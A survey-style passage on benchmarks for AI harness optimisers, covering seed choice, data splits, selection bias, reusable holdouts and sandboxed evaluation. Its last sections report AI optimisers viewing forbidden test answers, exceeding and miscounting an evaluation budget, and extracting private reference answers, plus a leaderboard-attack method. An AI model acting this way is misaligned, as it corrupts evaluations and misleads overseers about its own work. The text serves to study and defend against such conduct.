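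Three of the four models that produced harnesses for the selection, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, also took the first three places on the Evo-Bench leaderboard. The fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, is not on the leaderboard. One possible reason for the overlap is that models tend to write similar harnesses each time. The selection would then have kept the cases that these models' typical improvements solve, and dropped cases that respond to other kinds of improvement. This is an inference from comparing the two lists, and Huang and colleagues do not make it. The overlap may only reflect the strength of the three models, which would be a natural reason to choose them for the selection. Repeating the selection without a given model's three harnesses, and checking whether its lead shrinks, would help to settle the question.

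### Weak seeds, strong seeds and stubs

The seed affects both how much an optimiser can gain and what kind of work it has to do. Three of HarnessOpt-Bench's four seeds are working but naive agents. The fourth, for GAIA, is a stub that doesn't work and scores zero. The optimiser mostly has to find and fix the causes of failure in the working seeds, whereas for GAIA it has to build a working agent from the stub. Ursekar and colleagues tagged the edits in 20 runs per task. On GAIA, 17 runs edited the agent's start-up code and 18 changed how it submits answers. On each of the other three tasks, 4 to 6 runs edited the start-up code and 2 to 8 changed how the agent submits answers.

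An optimiser can do well with a less complete seed and poorly with a working one. GPT-5.6 Sol working through Codex had the highest GAIA score of any configuration, 0.49, but captured only 3% of the available room for improvement on BrowseComp-Plus, which has a working seed for researching questions in a fixed collection of documents. GAIA also has different questions and a different target model, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the seed. Ursekar and colleagues leave GAIA out of their overall model score and acknowledge that they did not vary the completeness of the seeds systematically. They suggest testing a controlled series of seeds next, from bare to mature.

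Another problem with a weak seed is that much of the possible improvement can come from swapping in a public harness. The team tested five off-the-shelf harnesses in place of each seed, with the same target model and test cases. On OfficeQA the seed scores 0.34, and mini-swe-agent, a small open-source coding agent, scores 0.73. Swapping it in would capture about 60% of the room for improvement, and only one of the ten optimiser configurations did better, at 63%. On the Terminal-Bench task, opencode would capture 48%, against 29% for the best optimiser. An optimiser could therefore do well on these tasks by recalling how public coding agents work, without much diagnosis, so part of the score probably measures knowledge of standard harness design.

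Evo-Bench's seed is even barer. It can run shell commands and finish a task but has no web search tools, although search tasks carry 40% of the overall score. About 13 of the 16.6 points the top optimiser gained came from search tasks. Evo-Bench therefore mostly tests construction on these tasks as well, even though its seed runs.

VeRO compares weak and strong starts more directly. Ursekar and colleagues wrote two agents for GAIA, both using GPT-4.1 mini. Pawn has four tools, a 25-line prompt and a limit of 20 turns, and it can read only text files. Knight has six tools, including Wikipedia and one that asks a language model to review the agent's work. It also has a 140-line prompt and a limit of 40 turns, and it can read PDF, Excel and Word files. They ran the optimiser 16 times on each agent, four times with each of four sets of instructions, and allowed five evaluations on GAIA's development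 cases in each run. They then tested the resulting agents on other GAIA questions and on two sets of factual questions, FACTS and SimpleQA.

They report the best gain among the runs, and on that measure Pawn gained more on all three tests. They conclude that the room for improvement shrinks as the starting agent becomes more sophisticated. Averaging the gains over all the runs gives a less tidy result:

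| | GAIA (87 questions) | FACTS (890) | SimpleQA (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pawn: starting score** | 19.5% | 54.7% | 68.9% |
| **Pawn: best gain** | +11.5 | +10.5 | +13.3 |
| **Pawn: average gain** | +5.7 | +0.5 | −2.1 |
| **Knight: starting score** | 43.7% | 64.7% | 84.4% |
| **Knight: best gain** | +6.9 | +5.6 | +4.5 |
| **Knight: average gain** | +2.7 | +2.7 | +1.0 |

The best of 16 noisy results is partly luck, especially on a small test. Knight's best gain on SimpleQA amounts to two questions. On GAIA, the task the optimiser was working on, Pawn's average gain was about twice Knight's, which supports the team's conclusion. On FACTS and SimpleQA, Knight had the better average change, and the typical edit to Pawn made it slightly worse at SimpleQA. A minimal agent seems to leave more room for harm as well as for improvement. In one run the optimiser gave Pawn a multi-step verification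 tool, which raised its GAIA score by almost 6 points but lowered its SimpleQA score by almost 18 because the tool interfered with answering simple factual questions.

Pawn, the weaker starting agent, gained more from optimisation, but its best version scored 31.0% on GAIA, below the 43.7% that Knight scored before any optimisation. A benchmark that reports only gains would not show this.

Gains over a mature seed can be so small that they are hard to measure. VeRO's study of command-line tasks started from Terminus-KIRA, an open-source agent that already solved 27 of the 89 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. The best of three optimisation runs produced an agent that solved 33, including 12 new tasks, but failed 6 that the seed had solved. The optimiser could study all 89 tasks while it worked, so the result doesn't show how well the agent would do on unseen tasks.

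### Splits, and how hidden the hidden cases are

After choosing their cases, designers have to decide how similar the hidden ones should be to those the optimiser can test on. Huang and colleagues made the two sets as alike as possible so that a good validation score would predict a good test score. Lu and colleagues did roughly the opposite in the Meta-Agent Challenge. For mathematics, the development problems come from the 2022 and 2023 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and the test problems from 2024 and 2025. For science, the development set has 591 multiple-choice questions from HLE, and the test set has 198 questions from a different benchmark, GPQA Diamond. For software engineering, both sets come from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, but with minimal overlap between the projects.

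Splitting at random gives the optimiser better information and makes the results easier to interpret. It also rewards harnesses that suit the quirks of one dataset, since the hidden cases share them. Taking the development and test cases from separate sources penalises that kind of fitting. But a drop in score between development and test may then come from overfitting or from a harder test, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone. Singularity-Bench combines both approaches in its reinforcement-learning task. Zhou and colleagues test the trained coding agent on 73 command-line tasks that the optimiser may use for validation, and on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the optimiser never sees.

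Small datasets force compromises in the splits. HarnessOpt-Bench puts 20% of each dataset into development, 40% into validation and 40% into test, which leaves its Terminal-Bench task with only 36 validation cases and 36 test cases. VeRO uses GAIA's 87 validation questions both to choose the best version of the agent and to report its score, because the answers to GAIA's official test are private. For the science questions, VeRO has no validation split and chooses the best version by its score on the development questions. Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting, but say that dividing the 98 questions any further would leave too few in each subject.

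Nearly all of the cases hidden during a run in these benchmarks come from public datasets, so the target model, the optimiser model or both may have been trained on the questions, and often the answers. Lu and colleagues call this a persistent risk of reusing existing benchmarks. They chose later years for the mathematics test, which reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the 2025 examination had been public for over a year when they published.

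Any answers the target model has memorised do limited damage to a measured gain, because they help the seed harness as much as the edited one. Their main effect is to leave less room for improvement. Filters for responsive cases also help. If the target model answers an Evo-Bench question from memory under all 12 harnesses, the question's score does not vary, so it cannot correlate positively with harness quality. VeRO's SimpleQA filter should likewise remove most questions whose answers the large models had memorised.

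Memorisation by the optimiser model is more serious, because it could favour one optimiser over another. A model that recognises the source of its development cases might add facts or hints to the harness that help on the hidden cases from the same source. Copying whole answers into the code would be easy to spot, and the Meta-Agent Challenge has an auditing agent that looks for it. But a useful hint about which documents to consult would look much like an ordinary improvement. VeRO lists leaked answers among the factors it did not control for.

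Exposure to the test data differs between Singularity-Bench's tasks. In the pre-training task, Zhou and colleagues score the new language model on 4,007 documents withheld from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The agent trains that model from scratch and offline, so anything the agent remembers of those documents is unlikely to reach the model. The reinforcement-learning task starts from GLM-4.7-Flash, an existing model that may already have been trained on the SWE-bench Verified problems.

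Testing on private cases would remove most of the risk. Huang and colleagues had private company workflows, but used them to produce the harnesses for selection and took all 448 test cases from public benchmarks. Had they tested on private cases, other researchers could not have checked or rerun the test without access to the companies' data.

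## Development traces, aggregate validation scores and hidden test tasks

HarnessOpt-Bench divides its cases into three sets and discloses a different amount about each, because the division alone doesn't protect the final score. The optimiser needs enough feedback to work out why a harness fails, but not so much that it can fit the harness to the cases that determine that score.

| Split | What the optimiser sees | Purpose |
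|---|---|---|
| **Development** | The cases, the result on each one, and the full record of each attempt | Finding out why the harness fails |
| **Validation** | One average score per evaluation | Choosing among candidates |
| **Test** | Nothing until it has nominated a candidate | Measuring the improvement |

A trace, the full record of an attempt, can help the optimiser work out why the attempt failed. In OfficeQA, for example, a trace can show whether the agent opened the wrong document or ran out of turns, and these call for different edits. The optimiser would learn only that most attempts fail if it saw just the average score over the 49 development questions. But an optimiser that sees full traces can also overfit by adding hints for the particular questions it has read.

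The optimiser sees only the target agent's average score on the validation cases, not the questions or which ones the agent got right, so it has nothing to write hints about. In a stress test in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), machine-learning agents could open individual validation samples, and their instructions named validation accuracy as the sole objective. On every task, the agents ended up training on the validation data, which made the validation score worthless as an estimate of performance on unseen data. The instructions pushed them towards this, so the result is close to a worst case. Without any validation score, an optimiser would have to choose candidates by their development scores, which favour harnesses that fit the development questions.

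Software outside the optimiser's reach keeps the test split secret until the optimiser has nominated a candidate. If the optimiser saw test scores earlier, it could nominate whichever candidate scored highest, and the test split would become a second validation split. In the VeRO study, Ursekar and colleagues likewise used the test split only to score the starting agent and the version with the best validation score. Under both rules, the people who build optimisers can still see the test scores, so a developer who adjusts a coding tool after each result gradually fits it to the test split.

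The Meta-Agent Challenge has only two sets of problems, with no independent set for choosing among versions of the agent. On the development problems, Lu and colleagues give the optimiser the overall accuracy and the result on each problem, but keep the reference answers in a separate container. If the optimiser changes its agent in response to particular failures and then checks the change on the same problems, it will tend to overrate the change. It could set some problems aside and look only at their average, but the benchmark doesn't require this. This makes sense if the aim is to test whether the optimiser can manage the whole development process, including its own overfitting. The rules of HarnessOpt-Bench manage part of that process for the optimiser.

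### How choosing the best candidate inflates its score

Even a bare average is misleading when it is used to select the best candidate, because the highest score tends to overstate that candidate's quality. The size of this selection bias depends on the number of candidates and cases. Suppose an optimiser scores each of four equally good candidates on 100 pass/fail validation cases, and each candidate has a 50% chance of passing any case. Each score then has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The highest of four independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring candidate looks about 5 points better than it is. With eight candidates, the average gap is 1.42 standard deviations, or about 7 points.

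The same calculation gives the average bias for other numbers of candidates and cases:

| Equally good candidates | 36 cases | 100 cases | 400 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4.7 points | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
| **4** | 8.6 points | 5.1 points | 2.6 points |
| **8** | 11.9 points | 7.1 points | 3.6 points |
| **16** | 14.7 points | 8.8 points | 4.4 points |

HarnessOpt-Bench's allowance on OfficeQA is close to four candidates on 100 cases, and its Terminal-Bench task matches the 36-case column. Each extra candidate adds less bias than the one before, and halving the bias takes four times as many cases. If an optimiser spread its four OfficeQA passes over sixteen candidates, testing each on a quarter of the questions, the bias would be about 18 points.

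When candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the noise. The highest-scoring of four candidates then scores about 7 points above the average candidate, and about half of that lead would remain on fresh cases. Choosing by validation score is still the right decision here, but the winning score is too high to report as the result.

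The example also assumes that the candidates' scores are independent. In practice, candidates face the same cases and often descend from one another, so they tend to pass and fail together, and the differences between them are less noisy. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) measured this in a run of GEPA, the evolutionary prompt tuner, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The per-question difference between the chosen prompt and the starting one had a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.181$, on a scale from 0 to 1. With $k = 9$ candidates and $n = 100$ validation questions, the approximate size of the selection noise is

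$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln k}{n}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 points. The run had reported a validation gain of 1.3 points. The paper also estimated what the best of nine candidates would gain by chance alone, and the median was 2.6 points, so the reported gain was smaller than luck would typically produce.

### How repeated averages leak information

Selection bias would arise even if the optimiser wrote all its candidates before the first evaluation. In practice, it writes each one after seeing the earlier scores. Each average score reveals a little about the validation cases, so an optimiser that keeps whatever raised the score accumulates edits that happen to suit those cases.

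*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a related problem in which a coding agent had to find a method for picking 32 of 107 computer-use tasks so that a model's results on the 32 would predict its score on all of them. The agent had the results of six models. After each attempt it received one number, the average prediction error when the method was fitted to five of the models and tested on the sixth. Over 34 attempts this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With only six models in the average, the agent could fit them almost perfectly without improving its predictions for a new model.

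Machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because entrants can submit repeatedly and see a score each time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how much a leaderboard can leak in the worst case. An entrant submits many random sets of yes/no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by taking the majority answer to each question. The majority vote adds up the small advantage that each kept set has on the hidden answers. By a rough calculation, with 400 random submissions and 4,000 hidden answers, the combined entry would score about 57% on the leaderboard and the best single submission about 52%. Both would be right half the time on new questions.

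In general, the error from picking the best of $k$ fixed submissions on $n$ cases grows like $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, while the error from combining them in this way grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. An optimiser in HarnessOpt-Bench can't combine submissions in exactly this way, because it submits harnesses and never sees the validation questions. But merging every edit that seemed to help into one candidate has a similar effect.

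The size of the leak also depends on how few cases the optimiser can evaluate at a time. If every question is pass/fail, a full pass over OfficeQA's 98 validation questions has only 99 possible averages, so the score reveals less than 7 bits of information. A list of which questions passed could reveal up to 98 bits. HarnessOpt-Bench lets the optimiser evaluate any subset of the validation cases, and an average over very few cases comes close to a per-case result. Optimisers probably made little use of this, since the median run requested only 8 evaluations.

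### Two ways to reuse a validation set safely

Two methods from 2015 reduce the leak by withholding most of the answers, and they allow many more evaluations than an ordinary validation set can support.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) starts from a counting argument that keeping feedback short limits overfitting, whatever the analyst does with it. If all the feedback so far fits into $b$ bits, it can have led the analyst to at most $2^b$ different next steps, so the chance of a misleading result is at most $2^b$ times what it would be for a step fixed in advance.

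Their reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout, makes most answers very short. The analyst may study one dataset freely, like a development split, and can query the other, the holdout, only through the algorithm. In the terms of an optimiser benchmark, with $S_{\text{dev}}$ and $S_{\text{val}}$ for a harness's scores on the two splits, it gives this answer:

$$a(H) = \begin{cases} S_{\text{dev}}(H) & \text{if } |S_{\text{val}}(H) - S_{\text{dev}}(H)| \le T + \text{noise} \\ S_{\text{val}}(H) + \text{noise} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

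If the development and validation scores agree to within a threshold $T$, the optimiser gets the development score it already knew and learns only that it has not overfitted. If they disagree, it gets the validation score with random noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from an overfitting budget $B$. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning scores.

The main theorem states that all answers will be within $\tau$ of the true score, with probability at least $1 - \beta$, as long as the analyst overfits fewer than $B$ times and the holdout has enough cases. For $m$ queries, it is enough that

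$$n \ge C \cdot B \cdot \frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

for some constant $C$, and for large $B$ the requirement grows only with about the square root of $B$. The number of queries enters only through its logarithm, so the analyst can ask a vast number of questions as long as few of them involve overfitting.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits a leaderboard, where only the best score so far matters. The organiser sets a margin $\eta$. When a new submission beats the best published score by more than $\eta$, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Someone whose submission is worse, equal or only slightly better therefore learns only that it did not clear the margin.

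The proof uses a similar counting argument. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can rise at most about $1/\eta$ times, however many submissions arrive. With a margin of 5 points and a seed that scores 0.34, there could be at most 13 improvements, and few possible histories of feedback would exist. With a well-chosen margin, the gap between the published score and the true score of the best submission is at most of the order of

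$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

for $k$ submissions, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ for an ordinary leaderboard under the attack. In a simulation of the attack with 4,000 hidden answers, the ordinary leaderboard gave a strongly biased score, and the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce for random submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found a weakness, which is that the number of cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. For an optimiser benchmark, the closest equivalent is a developer who runs many optimisers and pools what they learn.

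Neither guarantee is much use at the size of current optimiser benchmarks. The exact condition in Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about four million cases for eight queries, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, even with the smallest overfitting budget. The proof is very conservative, but even the standard bound for eight candidates fixed in advance requires about 1,150 cases, and OfficeQA's validation split has 98. With splits this small, limiting the number of evaluations, as HarnessOpt-Bench does, probably protects better.

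An optimiser can still apply the Ladder's rule itself. Blum and Hardt give a version that sets the margin from the data, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If two OfficeQA candidates differed on 30 of the 98 validation questions, the margin would be about 5.6 points. An optimiser that ignored smaller improvements would discard some good edits, but it would also accept fewer edits that scored higher only by chance.

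### How large the gap is in practice

The gap between validation and test scores in HarnessOpt-Bench is consistent with this theory but doesn't prove it, because Ursekar and colleagues couldn't rule out a mismatch between the two splits.

Even a random division of a small dataset can leave one half harder. On the Terminal-Bench task, which has 36 cases in each split, a difference of 5 to 10 points would not be surprising. Each task has one fixed division, so all its runs share the same mismatch, and we learn little from seeing many of them score lower on the test split. The comparison also uses the best validation score from any candidate, which may not be the candidate the optimiser submits.

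Scoring the seed on both splits would show how much harder the test cases are, and rerunning the submitted candidate several times on the validation cases would show how much of its original score was luck. Any remaining gap between its validation and test scores would mostly reflect edits that specifically suit the validation cases.

Studies that vary the size of the validation set provide more direct evidence. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) ran GEPA with 64 and with 256 validation items on two text-classification tasks:

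| | 64 validation items | 256 validation items |
|---|---|---|
| **TREC: reported gain minus held-out gain** | 7.2 points | 1.4 points |
| **Banking 77: reported gain minus held-out gain** | 10.5 points | 4.6 points |

The overstatement in the validation score shrank as the validation set grew, as expected from selection bias. The gain on held-out data was no smaller with 64 validation items than with more, so the small validation set inflated the score but did not lead GEPA to a worse prompt.

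Selection can also make the result worse. In the HotpotQA experiments, an optimiser called SkillOpt accepted one of 20 proposed edits because it raised the selection score from 0.620 to 0.776, but the held-out score fell by 3.2 points. *The Little Scientist* (2026) reports a more systematic case. Agents independently wrote programs to find patterns in DNA, and the experimenters picked the program with the best score on a small synthetic proxy. In one of two pools of programs, the winner's score on the full benchmark fell as the number of candidates grew. That pool contained some flawed programs that did very well on the proxy, and a larger sample was more likely to include one.

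An optimiser that nominates its own candidate, as in HarnessOpt-Bench, can reject one with a suspiciously high score. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent chose its final prompt from the whole history of its search and submitted one that it had never validated. That prompt scored 52.0% on 150 test questions, against 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The difference of four questions is well within the noise, so the result illustrates the strategy but is little evidence that it works.

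The gap can be much larger when the optimiser writes its own tests. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent the job of an applied scientist at a company. The agent interviews a simulated business user, builds another agent for a task such as checking invoices or handling airline bookings, and writes test cases to improve it. The benchmark then scores the finished agent on new data.

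The tests that agents wrote for themselves were usually small and too easy. The median test set had 7.5 cases, and in 86 of 132 builds the agent reached a near-perfect score on its own tests, including 26 builds where it did so on the first attempt. For Claude Opus 4.8, Srivastava and colleagues compared the agent's own grades with held-out scores over 24 optimisation steps from 13 builds, excluding 8 other builds where the first self-grade was already at the maximum. From the first to the last version, the self-grade rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, and the held-out score rose by 3.2.

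The self-grade showed the direction of changes in the held-out score better than their size. The two scores moved in the same direction in 10 of the 11 steps where both changed. In 6 other steps, the self-grade rose while the held-out score stayed the same. With 7 or 8 pass/fail cases, a single score can have a standard error of 18 points, so chance could account for much of the apparent gain. Selection bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because tests that an agent passes on its first attempt are also too easy.

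Srivastava and colleagues also compared builds with and without the optimisation stage for three models, each in two coding tools, and found no detectable effect on the final score. For Opus 4.8 in their own tool, optimisation changed the score by −2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −15.7 to +10.4, so a moderate benefit remains possible. HarnessOpt-Bench supplies the validation cases, so it does not measure whether an optimiser can write good tests, which a developer with no ready-made test set would also need it to do.

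### Whether richer feedback helps

Detailed feedback on development cases makes overfitting easier, so it has to improve the search enough to be worth the risk. Lee and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that it does. They compared three feedback conditions for a coding agent searching for text-classification harnesses. In all three, the agent could read the code of earlier candidates.

| Feedback on earlier candidates | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
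|---|---|---|
| **Scores only** | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| **Scores and written summaries** | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| **Full access, including traces** | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The median score is more reliable than the best score, because the best of many candidates scores highest partly by luck. Summaries did not help, perhaps because they left out details the agent needed to find the cause of a failure. In the main experiment, the harness that the full system found scored 48.6% on held-out tests, 7.7 points above the best hand-designed harness, so the gains extended beyond the cases used in the search.

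Other comparisons are harder to interpret. *EMHO* (2026), a paper on a system that improves the harnesses of embodied agents, compared feedback with and without traces and with and without a history of earlier edits. It concluded that both kinds of information help, but it measured this on the cases used for the search. In the VeRO study, Claude Code improved the target agents by about 3% on average when it had the full dataset and a metered model connection, and by 8% when it also had VeRO's tools for reading structured traces and restoring earlier versions. The tools changed several things at once, so the extra gain can't be credited to the traces alone. In HarnessOpt-Bench, runs that devoted more of their effort to reading evaluation output did not score higher.

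Lu and colleagues' results in the Meta-Agent Challenge suggest that frequent feedback matters less than what the optimiser does between evaluations. The number of evaluations barely predicted the final score, while runs with longer gaps between evaluations tended to do better. If repeated queries had caused serious overfitting, runs with many evaluations should have done noticeably worse on the test problems. The finding doesn't rule out overfitting, because the benefit of extra evaluations may have offset some of it.

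Showing the optimiser more examples before each edit does not reliably produce a better result. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026), a language model tried to improve a prompt and the code that extracts answers, using the traces of one, three or five examples for each edit. Across eight reasoning tasks, held-out accuracy was highest with one example on three tasks, with three examples on another three, and with five on the remaining two. Going from one example to five lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 81.0% on a movie-recommendation task, but raised it from 37.5% to 53.1% on a task about cause and effect.

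The team then varied the number of cases, the length of the traces and the starting code together while optimising an agent for command-line tasks. The scores of the 18 combinations ranged from 33% to 80%, and the highest came from five cases with half of each trace. Each score covers only 15 test tasks, so chance alone could give such scores a standard deviation of up to 13 points. The 18 scores have a standard deviation of 11 points, so the experiment can't establish that any of the three factors mattered.

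A follow-up with 50 or more test tasks per score is more informative. It starts from the fact that a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If the optimiser reads $B$ cases with up to $L$ steps of each trace, the number of tokens is roughly

$$C \approx c_{\text{code}} + B\,(c_{\text{task}} + c_{\text{step}} L)$$

where $c_{\text{code}}$ is the size of the harness, $c_{\text{task}}$ the fixed cost of describing a case and $c_{\text{step}}$ the cost of one step. For a fixed $C$, longer traces mean fewer cases. Nie and colleagues tested three ways of dividing the budget at each of five budgets, on both command-line tasks and software-engineering tasks. The longest traces gave the best score in only 2 of the 10 comparisons. A rule that aimed for about 8 steps per trace on the command-line tasks, and about 51 on the software tasks, came closer to the best result on average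 than always choosing the longest traces or the most cases. The rule sometimes failed badly, however. On the command-line tasks with a budget of 65,000 tokens, it led to a score of 44%, and traces of 31 steps led to 63%.

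## Trusted execution: rules enforced outside the optimiser's reach

A budget and a hidden test split protect a benchmark only if the optimiser cannot get round them. Most optimisers are coding agents, which would soon find hidden cases stored in a nearby folder. In HarnessOpt-Bench, Ursekar and colleagues keep the hidden cases, the credentials for paid model services and the code that enforces the budget out of the optimiser's sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which it works. These restrictions are built into the environment, so they hold whether or not the optimiser tries to follow them.

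The team calls this a trusted execution environment. In computer security, that phrase means a protected area of a processor that keeps a program's data secret even from the operating system. HarnessOpt-Bench's environment instead consists of sandboxes, a server and a gateway for model calls. It protects the benchmark against the optimiser and the code the optimiser writes, but it relies on the people who run the machines to be honest.

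### The path of an evaluation request

Suppose an optimiser has raised the OfficeQA agent's turn limit and needs to test whether the change helped. Its sandbox holds the agent's code, which it can edit, and the development cases and earlier evaluation results, which it can only read. It saves the edited code as a commit in Git, a version-control system, and the commit becomes a permanent record of that candidate.

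The optimiser then asks the evaluation server to run the candidate on a set of cases. The server runs outside the sandbox, where it keeps the hidden cases and tracks how much of its budget the optimiser has used. If the optimiser has used 343 of its 392 validation attempts on OfficeQA, it has 49 left, so the server won't run another full pass over the 98 questions.

For each attempt, the server starts a new sandbox with no special privileges and discards it afterwards. The candidate must be isolated as well as the optimiser, because the optimiser wrote the candidate's code, and that code has to see the hidden questions to answer them. Ursekar and colleagues give a more mundane reason for the fresh sandboxes: leftover changes to the environment would add noise to the scores.

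The target agent's model calls go through the gateway, which rejects any model that is not on the task's list and counts the tokens against the budget. A candidate that tried to switch to a stronger model outside the list would get no answer. The optimiser's own model calls also go through the gateway, but the benchmark only records their cost. The gateway labels its records of the target model's calls so researchers can later work out how many tokens each attempt used.

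The verifier then scores the attempts, and the server returns only the part of the result that the disclosure rules allow for that split. The server runs the test cases only after the optimiser has nominated a candidate.

Researchers can use the saved commits to audit the run afterwards. They can compare any two candidates line by line, check a candidate for copied answers, or rerun it with the same versions of its software libraries. Ursekar and colleagues also used the run records to calculate how optimisers spent their budgets, so others can recompute those figures without repeating any search.

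Other recent projects use a similar arrangement. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), which covers model training as well as harnesses, puts the agent and the grading service in separate containers (lightweight sandboxes), blocks outside network access and scores the chosen candidate on the test split exactly once. *AGL-SKILL* (2026), a study of coding tools as optimisers, sends the optimiser's model calls through a proxy that meters tokens and prevents web access. In Evo-Bench, Huang and colleagues run the target agent in its own sandbox and use the test tasks only after freezing the harness.

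*DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of how software agents manage their memory between sessions, only partially isolates the agent. The hidden files are absent from the agent's container, and the benchmark's developers planted a test file outside the container to confirm that the agent couldn't read it. If the isolation is unavailable, the run stops and is recorded as a failure. But the container needs a network connection to reach the language model, and only an instruction in the prompt keeps the agent away from the rest of the network, so *DreamBench-SWE* claims isolation only for files. A gateway like HarnessOpt-Bench's closes this gap if all of the sandbox's network traffic must pass through it.

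### VeRO's six requirements

In the earlier VeRO paper, Ursekar and colleagues had set out six requirements that any software for comparing optimisers should meet.

| Requirement | What it means | How VeRO meets it |
|---|---|---|
| **Versioning** | Every change to the target agent becomes a separate snapshot | An automatic Git commit after each file change |
| **Budget enforcement** | The software counts evaluations and blocks any beyond the limit | A single evaluation tool that deducts each request |
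| **Permission control** | The optimiser cannot reach test data, change the target model or edit protected files | File-access rules, and a data viewer that shows only permitted splits |
| **Reproducible execution** | The same version of the agent gives consistent results | Fixed library versions and isolated environments |
| **Structured tracing** | Records include inputs, outputs, intermediate steps and scores | A database of all evaluations |
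| **Standard observation interface** | Every optimiser gets the same information in the same way | Shared viewers and automatic checks |

Budget enforcement and permission control are meant to stop an optimiser from breaking rules. The other four would matter even if every optimiser followed the rules, because a comparison is unfair if one optimiser sees more than another, and hard to check if nobody can rerun a candidate. The standard interface takes some work to build, since coding tools edit files and run programs in different ways. VeRO attaches small programs called hooks to each tool, so a file edit triggers the same commit whichever tool made it.

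VeRO's separation is less strict than HarnessOpt-Bench's. In Ursekar and colleagues' published code, it runs evaluations in isolated processes started by the main program. It protects files with pattern-matching rules, which can miss files that the rules' author did not think of. HarnessOpt-Bench avoids that risk by keeping the hidden cases out of the sandbox.

### Two containers and a late-arriving checker

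The Meta-Agent Challenge, in which the optimiser writes a whole target agent, uses two containers. The optimiser develops its agent in one. The other holds the reference answers for the development and test problems, runs each submitted agent, enforces the quota on model calls and returns limited feedback. The optimiser can request a score on the development problems at any time during the 12 or 24 hours of development. Scoring on the test problems requires a secret code, which Lu and colleagues put in the final checking script. That script enters the optimiser's container only after development ends.

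Adding the script late protects its code, but the script still starts in a container that the optimiser has been changing for hours. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), a paper on protecting benchmarks for coding agents, warns that many benchmarks run their tests in an environment the agent has modified, which exposes the tests to interference. The Meta-Agent Challenge is less exposed because the answers stay in the other container. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the server starts the final test, so no part of the checker has to enter the optimiser's sandbox.

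Lu and colleagues add two checks that look for violations directly. A scanner searches the optimiser's Python files for forbidden libraries and connections. After each run, an auditing agent (Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code) reads the submitted code and the logs, and classifies the run as clean, suspicious or cheating.

### What happened when the rules were only written down

These protections would be unnecessary if optimisers reliably followed instructions. Ursekar and colleagues tested whether they do by running Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the optimiser, without VeRO's protections. Its task was to improve an agent that answers graduate-level science questions, with 98 questions for development and 100 for testing. The instructions allowed eight evaluations on the development questions and prohibited looking at test questions or answers, but nothing enforced these rules.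 Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked each of the optimiser's 258 messages for violations.

GPT-5.4 flagged ten. Four involved the optimiser displaying full test questions with their answers, which it first did while checking the dataset's format. The other six involved the budget. The optimiser had run ten development evaluations but counted them as nine, because two tested the same version of the agent. It then treated the total as within the limit of eight.

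The ten flags cover only three or four separate incidents, all in a single run. Six refer to one budget overrun, which the optimiser mentioned in six messages, and two of the test-data flags are a command and its output. The instructions were confusing. They allowed evaluations only on the development and validation questions, but the dataset had no validation questions, and the suggested workflow began and ended with an evaluation on the test questions. This might excuse some confusion about when to use the test split, but not displaying individual answers, which the rules clearly prohibited.

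In their conference summary of VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues write that without its guardrails "optimizers cheat". One run with one model is too little evidence for such a general statement, and the team does not show that the optimiser used the answers it had seen. But their case for enforcement doesn't depend on the optimiser's intent, because once it has read test answers, its test score may no longer measure performance on unseen questions. Researchers would discover this only by going through the full record of the run. VeRO's file rules and evaluation tool are designed to block both kinds of violation.

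### Attempts against enforced rules

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, where software enforces the rules, the auditor flagged 5 of 117 runs. Lu and colleagues report that none of the five raised its test score by breaking the rules, and their published scores are consistent with this. Three of the flagged runs were by GPT-5.3-Codex, and each had the lowest score of that model's three runs in its domain. A flagged run by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.468 on the software-engineering problems, close to the 0.464 of one of that model's clean runs. The team kept the flagged runs in the averages, so a model that wastes time on a failed attempt to break the rules gets a lower score.

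In a science run during the benchmark's development, GPT-5.3-Codex obtained the reference answers to all 591 development questions, which the second container was supposed to keep private. The answers did not help in the final test, which uses questions from a different dataset. The incident is a good reason to have both a container boundary and a separate test split.

The reliability of the figure of five depends on the auditor. To test the auditor, Lu and colleagues needed runs that contained violations, but the models almost always refused when told directly to find weaknesses in the benchmark. They instead gave the optimiser a task without a valid key for the target model, which made it very hard to do well honestly. The optimiser broke the rules in seven of the eight runs and produced a legitimate agent in the other. The auditor's verdict matched a human's on all eight.

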